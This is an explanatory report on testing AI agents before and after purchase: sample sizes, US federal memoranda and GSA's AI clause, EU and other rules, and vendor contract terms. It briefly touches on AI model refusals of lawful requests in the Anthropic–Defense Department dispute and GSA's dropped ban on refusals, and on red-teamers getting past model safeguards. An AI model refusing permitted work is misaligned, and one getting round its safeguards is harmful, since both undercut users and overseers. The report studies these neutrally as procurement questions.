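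Retesting is cheap because it only has to catch serious errors. A second tester could run 780 new conversations, a tenth of the original number, and flag any agent that made four or more wrongful refunds. It would flag an agent with a failure rate of 1% about 95% of the time, and one at the permitted limit of 0.1% less than 1% of the time. If the second tester checks one agent in five, as in Gujarat, the average cost is $520 per agent. If a tester falsified ten reports, there would be only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of those agents was retested.

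Full reports let the buyer see what the tester left out. An insurer that collects many reports from the same tester can also spot suspicious patterns. If nearly all of them record two or three wrongful refunds, just within the pass mark, the tester may be inventing results, as Gujarat's auditors did. Edelman suggests regulators could also make certifiers publish the complaints they receive, much as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

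**Liability for negligence** can deter careless work even if few buyers sue. If a tester that carelessly passed an agent with a 1% failure rate had a 10% chance of paying the retailer's extra $720,000 loss for the year, its expected cost would be $72,000, well above its $40,000 fee. But careful testers would face lawsuits too, and would charge more to cover them. Certifiers tend to avoid liability through their terms. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, and Edelman notes that lawsuits against rating agencies and auditors had mixed results.

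A single retailer can't set up a shared fund or change the law, but it can choose the tester, have the vendor pay a fixed fee, ask for the full report and pay a second tester to run 780 conversations. The retest would cost $2,600, about as much as six or seven wrongful refunds.

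## What governments ask of companies that sell them AI

A government can put testing rights into its standard terms and refuse to buy from companies that reject them, whereas a retailer has to bargain for a say in how its agent is tested. A government also has more reason to insist on testing, because someone whom its agent wrongly denies a pension can't go elsewhere, as a retailer's customer can. Even so, governments rarely ask a seller to prove how often its system fails. In the United States, the duty to test falls mainly on the agency that buys the system. The European Union puts that duty on the seller, but has postponed most of the relevant rules.

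### Who does what under US federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells federal agencies how to use and buy AI. When the White House (2025) announced two new OMB memoranda in April 2025, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed the slow adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. The memoranda are therefore meant to speed up buying as well as control it.

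M-25-21, which covers the use of AI, applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agent that decides disability claims would qualify, but one that refunds campsite bookings probably wouldn't. The agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. If the agency can't see the seller's code or model, it can query the system and study the answers, or give the seller test data and ask for the results. Giving the seller the data is easier, but it lets the seller prepare for the test.

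According to the National Law Review, the agency must also provide human oversight, offer affected people a remedy or appeal, and stop or pause any high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements. It can waive a requirement, but it must track the waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. These duties bind the seller only if the agency writes them into the contract.

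In M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) tells agencies to secure contract terms that let them monitor performance, protect their data and switch suppliers.

M-26-04, from December 2025, applies only to large language models. It implements an executive order against what President Trump calls "woke AI". The order lets agencies buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Sellers must supply some basic documents, and agencies can ask for more. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), agencies can also request test results, such as bias evaluations or benchmark scores for helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. A seller could meet such a request with scores for the underlying model, without testing the finished agent.

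| Memorandum | The agency's duties | What the seller has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Test high-impact AI before use, monitor it, and stop using it if it does not comply | Only what the contract requires |
| M-25-22 | Write contracts that allow monitoring and a change of supplier | Whatever those contract terms require, such as limits on using agency data |
| M-26-04 | Collect documents about language models and put the neutrality rules into contracts | A usage policy, a description of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers; test results if the agency asks |

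Fox Rothschild advises companies that build on someone else's model to demand the same documents from the model's developer. A federal rule can therefore produce evidence that private buyers can also use, if the seller is willing to share it.

### How the GSA clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that the rest of the federal government uses to buy commercial products. Its main catalogue of these contracts is the Multiple Award Schedule. In 2026, GSA wrote a standard AI clause, 552.239-7001, that gives the government its own right to test the AI it has bought.

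GSA released the first draft of its clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The draft would have gone into every GSA contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2026), it would have let the government run benchmarks at any time using undisclosed methods, and suspend or terminate a system that did badly. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) highlighted that sellers would also have had to grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful" purpose, and that their systems could not have refused a request because of the seller's own discretionary policies.

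The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the ban on refusals could conflict with the same draft's requirement for truthful answers. Model providers sometimes make a model refuse questions in fields where it can't answer reliably. If the seller removes those refusals, the system will give more wrong answers.

GSA postponed the clause, extended the comment period and published a new draft on 17 June. GSA now said the clause was about protecting data in large language models, and asked for comments before deciding how to proceed. The June draft dropped the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The draft also narrowed the licence, protected trade secrets and gave sellers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

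But the June draft also reached further down the supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that it would bind developers, operators and integrators that had no contract with the government.

At the end of September, GSA issued the final text as a "class deviation", which lets it use new contract language before formal rulemaking. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) explains how such deviations work. Contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts for the government, may use the new text immediately and must use it from its effective date, which was 19 October for the AI clause. They may also add it to existing contracts, though the seller should get something in return. The text stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it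 into a regulation.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | At any time, by undisclosed methods | At any time; the government reveals its benchmarks only if it penalises a seller for biased AI | Automated assessments, including benchmarks on the system in use |
| Suspension | Allowed | Until the seller fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Seller pays, with no cap | Seller pays up to a cap set by the contracting officer | Seller pays up to 25% of the affected order |
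| Other companies bound | Service providers | The model's whole supply chain | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The final clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not cover AI that a seller uses only within its own business. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

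### What industry wanted changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on its AI clause over the summer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule altogether (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

Many objections concerned responsibility for another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that a company that assembles a system can't be responsible for a model it doesn't control. This is a reasonable point about who causes a problem, since the model's provider may change it without asking the seller. It is a weaker reason to excuse the seller from testing, because the seller can check how its own product behaves after the change, and the agency has no contract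 with anyone else.

The trade association PSC (2026) raised a related problem with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer that gives its model away may never learn that a contractor has used it, and has no reason to sign a contract about it. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed that obligations follow the data, "not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and the final clause binds only subcontractors that handle government data.

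GSA also exempted "fully open" models from rules on foreign control. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that a model qualifies only if its developer publishes the architecture, code and training data as well as the weights. Most well-known "open" models don't meet that standard.

The Business Software Alliance (2026) had less success when it asked for a gentler standard, "commercially reasonable efforts", and for responsibility to be shared among the companies involved. The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, but it requires "best efforts", usually a stricter standard, when the seller vets its subcontractors. The prime contractor, which signs with the government, remains responsible for carrying out the clause.

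People outside the industry also objected to the political language. GSA deleted most references to "unbiased AI principles", and *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the change. She considered the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she didn't know exactly what that meant.

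Her objection also raises a measurement problem. Two graders can agree on whether a refund broke a written policy, but if they can't agree on which answers are ideological, the failure rate depends on who grades, and a hostile official could choose the grader.

### What the government can test

Under the final clause, the government can run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, ideological content and any other factor it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that the government can run its benchmarks on the system as deployed and configured for its own users, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools and connections this requires.

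This solves two of the problems described earlier. The seller can't submit a better copy of its agent for the test, and the agency can repeat the test after an update.

A live agent could pay out real money during a test, so the agency needs test accounts or a switch that diverts the payments. The vendor's duty to provide tools and interfaces gives the agency grounds to ask for these, but the agency would be wise to specify them before signing.

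According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the right to test overrides the seller's conflicting policies, terms of service and any conditions that users accept by clicking a button. Some software licences forbid customers to run benchmarks. Without the override, an official who clicked to accept such a licence might waive a right that GSA had spent seven months negotiating.

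According to Zava, the clause also requires a summary of the steps an agent took, the models that handled each request, the information retrieved and any access by human reviewers. The clause rightly states that this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary has to cover only what the system already records. If an agent keeps no log of its payments, the summary may not help the agency trace a wrongful payment, so Zava recommends pulling a sample summary during the pilot and checking it for gaps.

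Under the clause, the seller must provide documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles if the government asks for them. Neither Will nor Zava reports that the clause sets a pass mark or requires a test report before the sale. The seller doesn't have to show how many times it ran its agent, how many failures it found or what failure rate remains plausible. The clause gives agencies access to evidence, but that evidence is of little use to an agency without its own test.

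In comments on the June draft, the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks when it signs a contract and to give sellers time to fix failures. Keeping the questions secret stops sellers from preparing for the test, but secrecy about the pass mark is harder to defend. A test that allows no failures rejects many good agents, and a seller that doesn't know the test's design can't tell whether its agent is bad or failed by chance.

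The agency could publish the definition of a failure, the number of trials and the pass mark, so that sellers know the standard they must meet, but keep the test conversations secret.

### Updates and replacement models

The clause also covers changes after the sale. If a contractor identifies a material change that makes the system less truthful or worse at its work, weakens its safeguards or materially increases bias, the contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects the contractor found.

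The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after it took effect. Suppose a federal agency uses the refund agent on the same scale as the retailer, and an update raises the agent's failure rate from 0.1% to 1%. If the contractor notices on the first day and reports on the seventh, the agency loses about $14,000 more than usual before it learns of the change. If the contractor takes 60 days to notice and another seven to report, the extra loss is about $132,000. A contractor that rarely tests its agent will find few changes to report, so the notice duty works much better alongside a duty to test.

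The agency gets more warning when a contractor replaces a model. Before withdrawing the old model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to offer access to both it and its successor for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. The agency can test the successor in that time only if it has prepared. Preparing a new set of 7,800 conversations would take about four people working full time for all 30 days. If the agency already has 1,000 past conversations with known correct outcomes, it can compare the two models within days.

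The 30-day period isn't guaranteed when an outside provider retires its model. The contractor must then pass on the provider's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor. In a recent example given by Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that took all five business days would have left its client 54 days to choose, test and install a replacement.

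OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation service on the same date, so a team that relied on it to compare models would also have had to replace its test system. An agency that keeps its test cases and grading rules in a form it can run elsewhere avoids this problem.

### Suspension and the cost of failure

The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time". In this respect it is harsher than the June draft, which tied suspension to performance problems and let it last until the seller had fixed them. The change helps an agency whose agent has begun to send out wrongful payments, because the agency can stop the agent immediately without first proving a failure rate. But the seller gets no target to meet, and an official could suspend a system for reasons unrelated to its performance.

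The executive order on "woke AI" required agencies to charge a seller for the cost of removing its system if they terminated its contract for breaking the rules. A small company could not easily judge how large that bill might be. In the final clause, GSA capped it at 25% of the affected order.

On a $150,000 order, the cap is $37,500. If the agency spends $60,000 to remove the refund agent, recover its data and return to the old system, the agency pays the remaining $22,500. The cap applies only to removal costs, so it does not settle who pays for the wrongful refunds. At a failure rate of 1%, those would come to $800,000 a year and matter far more to both sides.

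The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. When the contract ends, it must permanently delete government data, including copies and any models it adapted with that data, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. An agency in dispute over the agent's failures should therefore copy the logs before asking for the deletion certificate.

### When the buyer and seller disagree about good behaviour

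A test can show whether an agent behaves as the buyer wants, but not whether the seller is willing to provide that behaviour. In early 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic had a dispute over which uses of Claude Anthropic would allow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

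Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the government responded by ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and GSA removed it from the Multiple Award Schedule. Baker Botts saw GSA's March draft clause as an attempt to impose the department's demand on every AI seller.

Suppose an evaluator sent Claude 100 lawful requests of a kind that Anthropic forbids, and Claude refused 95 of them. Anthropic would count those refusals as successes, while the department would count them as failures. More trials would make the refusal rate more precise but wouldn't resolve this disagreement. The two sides would have to agree in the contract on which refusals count as failures, and if they couldn't, the department would need another supplier.

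Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Civilian purchasing has since recovered. In September, GSA extended its offer of Claude to agencies at $1 per user until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 28 October, MeriTalk (2026) reported a broader deal that charges agencies by use, with a 40% discount. These price agreements do not settle the dispute with the Defense Department over permitted uses.

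### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates sellers directly, whether they sell to governments or private companies. Its main testing duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits or that employers use to select job applicants. The retailer's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, though it has to tell customers they are dealing with AI.

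Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the seller has to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the seller defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. The seller also has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This is much closer to a test specification than anything in the American rules, because the seller has to set a pass mark before seeing the results.

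But the Act does not set a minimum accuracy level. One seller of a benefits agent might allow it to reject 1% of valid claims, and another 5%. Out of 100,000 valid claims, the first agent could wrongly reject 1,000 and the second 5,000, and both sellers could argue that their threshold was appropriate. For most high-risk uses, the seller also checks its own compliance. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and products like medical devices that already needed an outside assessment. A public buyer will get a measured accuracy figure, but it will often come from the seller, which benefits from a good result.

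The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards setting out how sellers could comply were late. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties to evaluate those models and test them with simulated attacks, but these tests cover large-scale dangers rather than the everyday mistakes of an agent that handles benefits.

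A city or other public buyer can use the EU's model contractual clauses for AI to demand test evidence in 2026 that the law won't require until the end of 2027. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, the seller promises the buyer that it will meet the AI Act's requirements, including testing before delivery, and the buyer can audit the seller's compliance.

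The clauses are voluntary and don't cover price, acceptance or liability, so the buyer still has to decide what happens if the agent fails. The buyer also has to supply the numbers, such as an acceptable failure rate. If a city copies the testing clause without adding that rate, the clause gives it very little assurance.

### Britain, Australia and the American states

The United Kingdom has no general law on testing AI before a public body buys it. Government guidance advises departments to plan for testing throughout a system's life and to make sure they can scrutinise how it works. The Procurement Act 2023, which covers public purchasing more generally, normally requires a public body that signs a contract worth more than £5 million to publish at least three performance indicators and report at least once a year on how the supplier did against them.

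That Act does not require any indicator to measure an agent's mistakes, but a department could choose one that does. It might publish a limit of one wrongful payment per 1,000 decisions and have an outside tester check a random sample each year. Other public bodies could then see the results before buying from the same supplier, which would address the shortage of public evidence about agents. A department could instead choose three indicators about response times and learn nothing about wrongful payments. The refund agent, at $150,000 a year, would fall far below the threshold.

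The British government has put more effort into the supply of testers. Its September 2025 plan for the AI assurance market proposed a professional code of ethics, a description of the skills testers need and guidance on the information companies should give them. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund. The plan puts professional standards for testers before certifying AI products, partly because there are few settled methods to certify against. This order is sensible, although a qualified tester still has a reason to be lenient if the vendor pays them.

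Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model AI clauses that federal buyers can add to their contracts. Some cover suppliers that use AI while providing another service, such as a consultant who drafts a report with a chatbot, and others cover the purchase of an AI system. As in the EU, the clauses bind a supplier only once a buyer puts them in a contract, and the buyer has to add any failure rate it wants the supplier to meet.

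Some American states have binding rules. In California, companies bidding for state contracts have to disclose whether their product includes generative AI, and the department that wants to buy it has to assess the risk. The state can then add special terms or reject the bid, and a company that hides its use of AI may lose the contract. Under state guidance, departments should also test models adequately before buying them. Disclosure matters because a department that thinks it is buying ordinary software won't test it for invented answers.

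Connecticut has gone further on discrimination. Since February 2024, its state agencies have had to assess whether an AI system would lead to unlawful discrimination before putting it into use. If the head of an agency concludes that it would, the agency can't use it. An agent could still pass if it made serious mistakes equally often for everyone.

| Rules | Who tests | When | Against what | What follows a failure |
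|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: OMB memoranda | The agency | Before it uses high-impact AI, with monitoring afterwards | Criteria the agency sets | The agency stops or pauses the use, or grants a waiver |
| US: GSA clause | The government, if it chooses | During the contract | The government's own benchmarks, with no fixed pass mark | Suspension, or termination with up to 25% of the order for removal costs |
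| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems | The seller, with an outside body for some products | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Thresholds the seller defines in advance | Correction or withdrawal, and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |
| EU: model clauses | The seller, with a right of audit for the buyer | Before delivery | The Act's requirements and any figures the buyer adds | Whatever the rest of the contract provides |
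| UK: guidance and Procurement Act | Whoever the contract names | At least yearly reporting on most contracts above £5 million | Published indicators, which need not cover AI failures | A published assessment and any remedies in the contract |
| Australia: model clauses | Whoever the contract names | As the contract provides | Requirements the buyer adds | Whatever the contract provides |
| California | The department assesses risk and is advised to test | Before purchase | State risk guidance | Special terms or rejection of the bid |
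| Connecticut | The agency | Before use | The ban on unlawful discrimination | The agency can't use the system |

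## Writing a contract that makes the evidence count

A federal agency can use the testing right in GSA's standard clause, but a retailer has only the rights in its own contract. If the refund agent fails a test and the contract sets no consequence for failure, the retailer still owes the $150,000 fee. Vendors usually offer their own standard terms first, which promise very little about how an agent will behave.

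### What standard terms promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover vendors that build agents on its models, offer the service "as is" and require customers to judge whether the answers suit their purpose. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 and Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) go slightly further, with a warranty that the product will work broadly as its documentation describes. That may not help a buyer whose agent sends refunds to the wrong people, because documentation normally describes features, not failure rates. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026), which cover AI coding agents, offer no guarantee of quality "unless otherwise agreed upon in writing in an Order Form", the document that lists what the customer is buying.

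| Company | Warranty on quality | Liability cap | Seller's indemnity | Testing by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | 12 months' fees | Intellectual-property claims | No ban on testing or on publishing results |
| OpenAI | Matches the documentation | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Intellectual-property claims | No bypassing of safety measures |
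| Salesforce | Matches the documentation | 12 months' fees | Intellectual-property claims | No benchmarking |
| Cognition | None, unless the order form adds one | 12 months' fees | Intellectual-property claims | No publishing of results |

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from claims by outsiders. None of these indemnities would cover money that an agent gives away. The caps also seem stable. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page that tracks changes to OpenAI's agreement, shows the same cap in the version dated 1 January 2026.

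A vendor that uses OpenAI's model to build a refund agent for a retailer has to indemnify OpenAI against claims about the agent. If the model misreads a refund policy, the vendor is unlikely to recover the loss from OpenAI. The vendor therefore has an understandable reason not to promise the retailer more than OpenAI promised the vendor.

These contracts are fairly typical. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack used data from the contract-rating company TermScout to compare AI vendors' contracts with those of online software sellers generally. Liability caps were about equally common, appearing in 88% of the AI contracts and 81% of the others. But only 17% of the AI contracts promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of the others. Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, so these figures are only a rough guide.

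*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently left users responsible for checking the output. Treude considers this coherent for tools used under close human supervision, but less clearly adequate for agents that carry out many steps alone. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of generative AI services, found that none of the terms it examined stated what the service was suitable for. A customer would therefore struggle to argue that a product had failed at its intended job.

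Some vendors also restrict testing. Salesforce's customers may not use its services for "monitoring their availability, performance or functionality" or for other benchmarking, and Certinia (2026), another business-software company, uses almost the same wording. Read literally, this wording would stop the retailer from counting its own agent's wrongful refunds. Salesforce may never enforce it that way, but a retailer that plans a formal test should get written permission. In 2025, xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses banned tools used to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) replaced those terms on 27 October, and buyers should check the new version for a similar ban.

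Red teaming also needs permission. Testers who get past a model's safeguards may breach OpenAI's ban on bypassing safety measures, and a customer that breaches the ban loses its protection against claims for indirect losses. Cognition allows private tests but forbids customers to "publicly publish benchmarks or performance information". Under a ban like that, each new buyer has to pay for its own test, which may repeat an earlier buyer's findings.

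### The clauses a buyer needs

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU, lists priority provisions for AI contracts, including performance measures, testing information, audit rights, notice of changes and incidents, record retention and remedies. For the refund agent, the retailer could add an acceptance test and a right to suspend. The table gives simplified wording in the order the retailer would need it.

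| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Existing results | The vendor has tested the agent thoroughly. | The vendor attaches every test of wrongful payments from the past 12 months, including failed and abandoned ones, with the number of scenarios, trials and failures. |
| Acceptance test | The buyer accepts the agent on delivery. | The buyer owes no fee until the agent makes three or fewer wrongful refunds in 7,800 conversations from the buyer's own records. |
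| Warranty | The agent will work substantially as documented. | The vendor is in breach if ten or more of 500 randomly chosen refunds in a quarter are wrongful. |
| Logs | The vendor will provide reasonable information on request. | The buyer can export every message, order record, tool call and payment, with the agent's version, for two years. |
| Changes | The vendor may update the agent at any time. | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model, instructions or tools, and keeps the old version available while the buyer retests. |
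| Incidents | The vendor will report security breaches that affect the buyer's data. | The vendor reports within 72 hours any unauthorised payment by the same version of the agent at any client. |
| Suspension | The vendor may suspend the service. | The buyer may stop automatic refunds at any time, and pays no fee until the vendor repairs a confirmed fault. |
| Remedies | Service credits are the buyer's only remedy. | The vendor repays wrongful refunds above the agreed rate, and the buyer may leave after two breaches in a year. |

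The retailer should put these clauses in the order form. Both Salesforce and Cognition give the order form priority over their standard terms, but treat any terms in a customer's own purchase order as void.

### Existing results and the acceptance test

A failure rate quoted in a sales meeting may have no legal force. Salesforce's agreement, for example, replaces all earlier proposals and representations, so the retailer has to attach the figure to the order form to rely on it. The retailer also needs permission to show the results to its tester and insurer. Without Salesforce's consent, a customer may show the contract's terms only to its affiliates, lawyers and accountants.

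A vendor will probably want to keep its test results confidential, so it could share them on condition that the retailer does not disclose them. OpenAI already lets each business customer request its latest independent security audit once a year on the same condition. Requesting the results also lets the retailer find out before paying if the vendor has none.

The acceptance test then shows how the agent handles the retailer's own cases. Salesforce normally invoices in advance and does not refund fees, so without an acceptance-test clause the retailer would pay before learning how the agent performs. The retailer can test earlier in a free trial, but it should give the agent only invented orders, because Salesforce accepts no liability during a trial, or at most $1,000 where the law doesn't allow a complete exclusion. The retailer should also test the released product rather than a preview,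 because OpenAI's *Service Terms* exclude preview features from its indemnities, and Cognition excludes them from its indemnity and warranties.

The vendor may worry that the retailer will pick impossible cases to avoid paying. Drawing the conversations at random from last year's records prevents this, and the two sides can name an independent person to settle disputed grades. The vendor will also want a retest if the agent fails. Allowing one retest on new conversations raises the chance that an agent exactly at the 0.1% limit passes from 5% to about 10%. If the retailer pays for the first test and the vendor pays for the retest, the vendor has a reason to find faults before it submits the agent.

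### A warranty with a number in it

Mack reports that vendors argue that AI is probabilistic and that rigid warranties are hard to enforce. Although no vendor can honestly promise that its agent will never make a mistake, it can promise a maximum failure rate, and the contract can allow for chance variation.

Suppose a tenth of the retailer's conversations end in a refund, or 5,000 a quarter. A failure rate of 0.1% of conversations is then 1% of refunds. Conversations without a refund can't contain a wrongful one, so grading 500 refunds is about as informative as grading 5,000 conversations, and costs about $1,700 instead of $17,000. An agent exactly at the limit would average five wrongful refunds in the sample. If the contract sets the threshold at ten or more, that agent would trigger a false alarm in about 3% of quarters, while an agent with three times that failure rate would reach the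 threshold in about 93%.

The vendor can fairly object that the retailer controls some of the causes, since it might write an ambiguous policy or run a promotion that attracts fraudsters. The contract can exclude refunds that the written policy allowed, and let either side ask for a new limit if the mix of conversations changes.

### Logs, updates and incidents

The retailer can't enforce this warranty without records. Salesforce has no duty to keep a customer's data for more than 30 days after the contract ends, and OpenAI normally deletes customer content within 30 days. A dispute over the final quarter's refunds could easily last longer, so the retailer should export its logs throughout the contract. If the vendor objects that full logs would reveal its instructions to the model, it can replace the instructions with a version number and keep the originals for a tester to inspect.

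Standard terms on updates are loose. Cognition can change its service at its own discretion and promises only commercially reasonable efforts to warn customers of a material degradation. OpenAI notifies customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do, and gives them five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that raises the rate of wrongful refunds from 0.1% to 1% might not trigger a notice, because the agent would still have all its functions.

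A vendor can't keep an old version running for every client indefinitely, and it has to fix security holes quickly. The contract can therefore limit the overlap between old and new versions to 30 days and exempt urgent fixes, as long as the vendor reports them by the next working day and the retailer can retest afterwards.

Incident reports should cover incidents at the vendor's other clients, because a fault may appear there first. If the vendor reports that its agent refunded another client's customers twice, the retailer can switch off automatic refunds before the same thing happens to it. The vendor may fear that reporting an incident would breach confidentiality or admit fault. It can leave out the other client's name, and the contract can state that a report is not an admission of liability.

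### Suspension and remedies

Standard terms mostly let only the seller suspend the service. Anthropic, for instance, can suspend access if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. The retailer needs a switch that stops the agent's payments without the vendor's help, and it should not have to pay the fee while the agent is off. The switch is worth more than the fee relief, because an agent with a 1% failure rate gives away about $2,200 a day, while the daily fee is about $410. The vendor may suspect that the retailer will invent faults to avoid the fee in a quiet month, so fee relief should depend on evidence from the logs.

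**Withholding payment** is the easiest remedy to enforce, because the retailer already has the money. The retailer could withhold $30,000 of the first year's fee until the agent passes its first quarterly check. The vendor will want a fixed date for that check so that the retailer can't delay payment.

**Credits** reduce a future bill. Mack suggests them, along with retraining the model, as remedies for poor performance. They suit small lapses, but a 10% credit is worth only $15,000 a year, while a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 1% costs the retailer $720,000.

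**Repayment** matches the loss more closely. If 12 of the 500 sampled refunds are wrongful, the best estimate for the quarter is 120 out of 5,000, or 70 more than the agreed rate allows. At $400 each, the vendor would owe $28,000. All four companies' standard terms exclude indirect losses, so the contract should state that wrongful refunds are direct losses.

**Termination** lets the retailer leave but does not compensate it for past losses. Under Salesforce's terms, a customer's only remedy for a broken warranty is to give 30 days' notice, end the contract if the fault remains, and recover prepaid fees for the unused period. A retailer that left halfway through the year would get back $75,000 in fees, but an agent with a 1% failure rate would already have cost it $400,000.

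**An indemnity** could cover claims by outsiders, such as a customer whose bank details the agent revealed. Vendors attach conditions to their indemnities. Treude notes that OpenAI's protection for outputs does not apply if a business customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The refund vendor could reasonably ask for a similar condition, so that it doesn't pay for a leak caused by the retailer switching off a filter. It will also want a limit on the total amount it could have to pay.

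### How a liability cap affects testing

Suppose the agent has a 3% chance each year of a failure that costs the retailer $2 million, perhaps because it exposes thousands of customers' payment details. The vendor can reduce that chance to 1% by spending $25,000 a year on testing and repairs. Whether this saves the vendor money depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay.

| Vendor's maximum liability | Expected payment without testing | Expected payment with testing | Saving | Result after spending $25,000 |
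|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (the full loss) | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 | Gains $15,000 |
| $1.25 million | $37,500 | $12,500 | $25,000 | Breaks even |
| $150,000 (one year's fee) | $4,500 | $1,500 | $3,000 | Loses $22,000 |

The break-even cap is the cost of testing divided by the reduction in risk, or $25,000/0.02 = $1.25 million. With the standard cap of one year's fee, a vendor that cares only about these costs won't test, even though testing would save the two companies $15,000 a year between them. A vendor that expects to lose other clients after a failure has another reason to test.

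With the standard cap, the retailer bears the other $1.85 million. Testing would reduce the retailer's expected loss by 2% of that, or $37,000 a year. The retailer would therefore gain by paying the vendor $25,000 to do the testing, provided it could check the work.

The retailer can also pay for a higher cap. Customers can often choose more expensive enterprise deals with higher caps, according to IAPP's *Contracting Around AI*. Raising the cap to $1.25 million would increase the vendor's expected yearly cost from $4,500 to $37,500, so the vendor would want at least $33,000 more. If the vendor then tested, the retailer's expected loss would fall by $48,000, from $55,500 to $7,500. The vendor would also risk its own money if it tested carelessly.

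A low cap matters less when one test protects many clients. If the same fault threatens nine clients, each with a $150,000 cap, testing saves the vendor $27,000, which covers the test's cost. But the vendor can't spread the cost of testing one retailer's refund policy, because no other client benefits.

But a high cap is worth little if the vendor can't pay. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* raises this concern about uninsured indemnities. A start-up with $400,000 and no insurance can lose at most $400,000, whatever its cap. Testing would save it only $8,000 in expected payments, so the retailer should ask for proof of insurance along with the higher cap.

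### Who can get these terms

Suppose the vendor makes a 20% profit on every contract. The retailer pays $150,000 a year, which yields $30,000 in profit, so the vendor would rather lose the deal than accept a demand that costs $33,000. A bank that pays $3 million yields $600,000 in profit, so the vendor can easily afford the same demand. Twenty such retailers negotiating together would have about as much influence as the bank.

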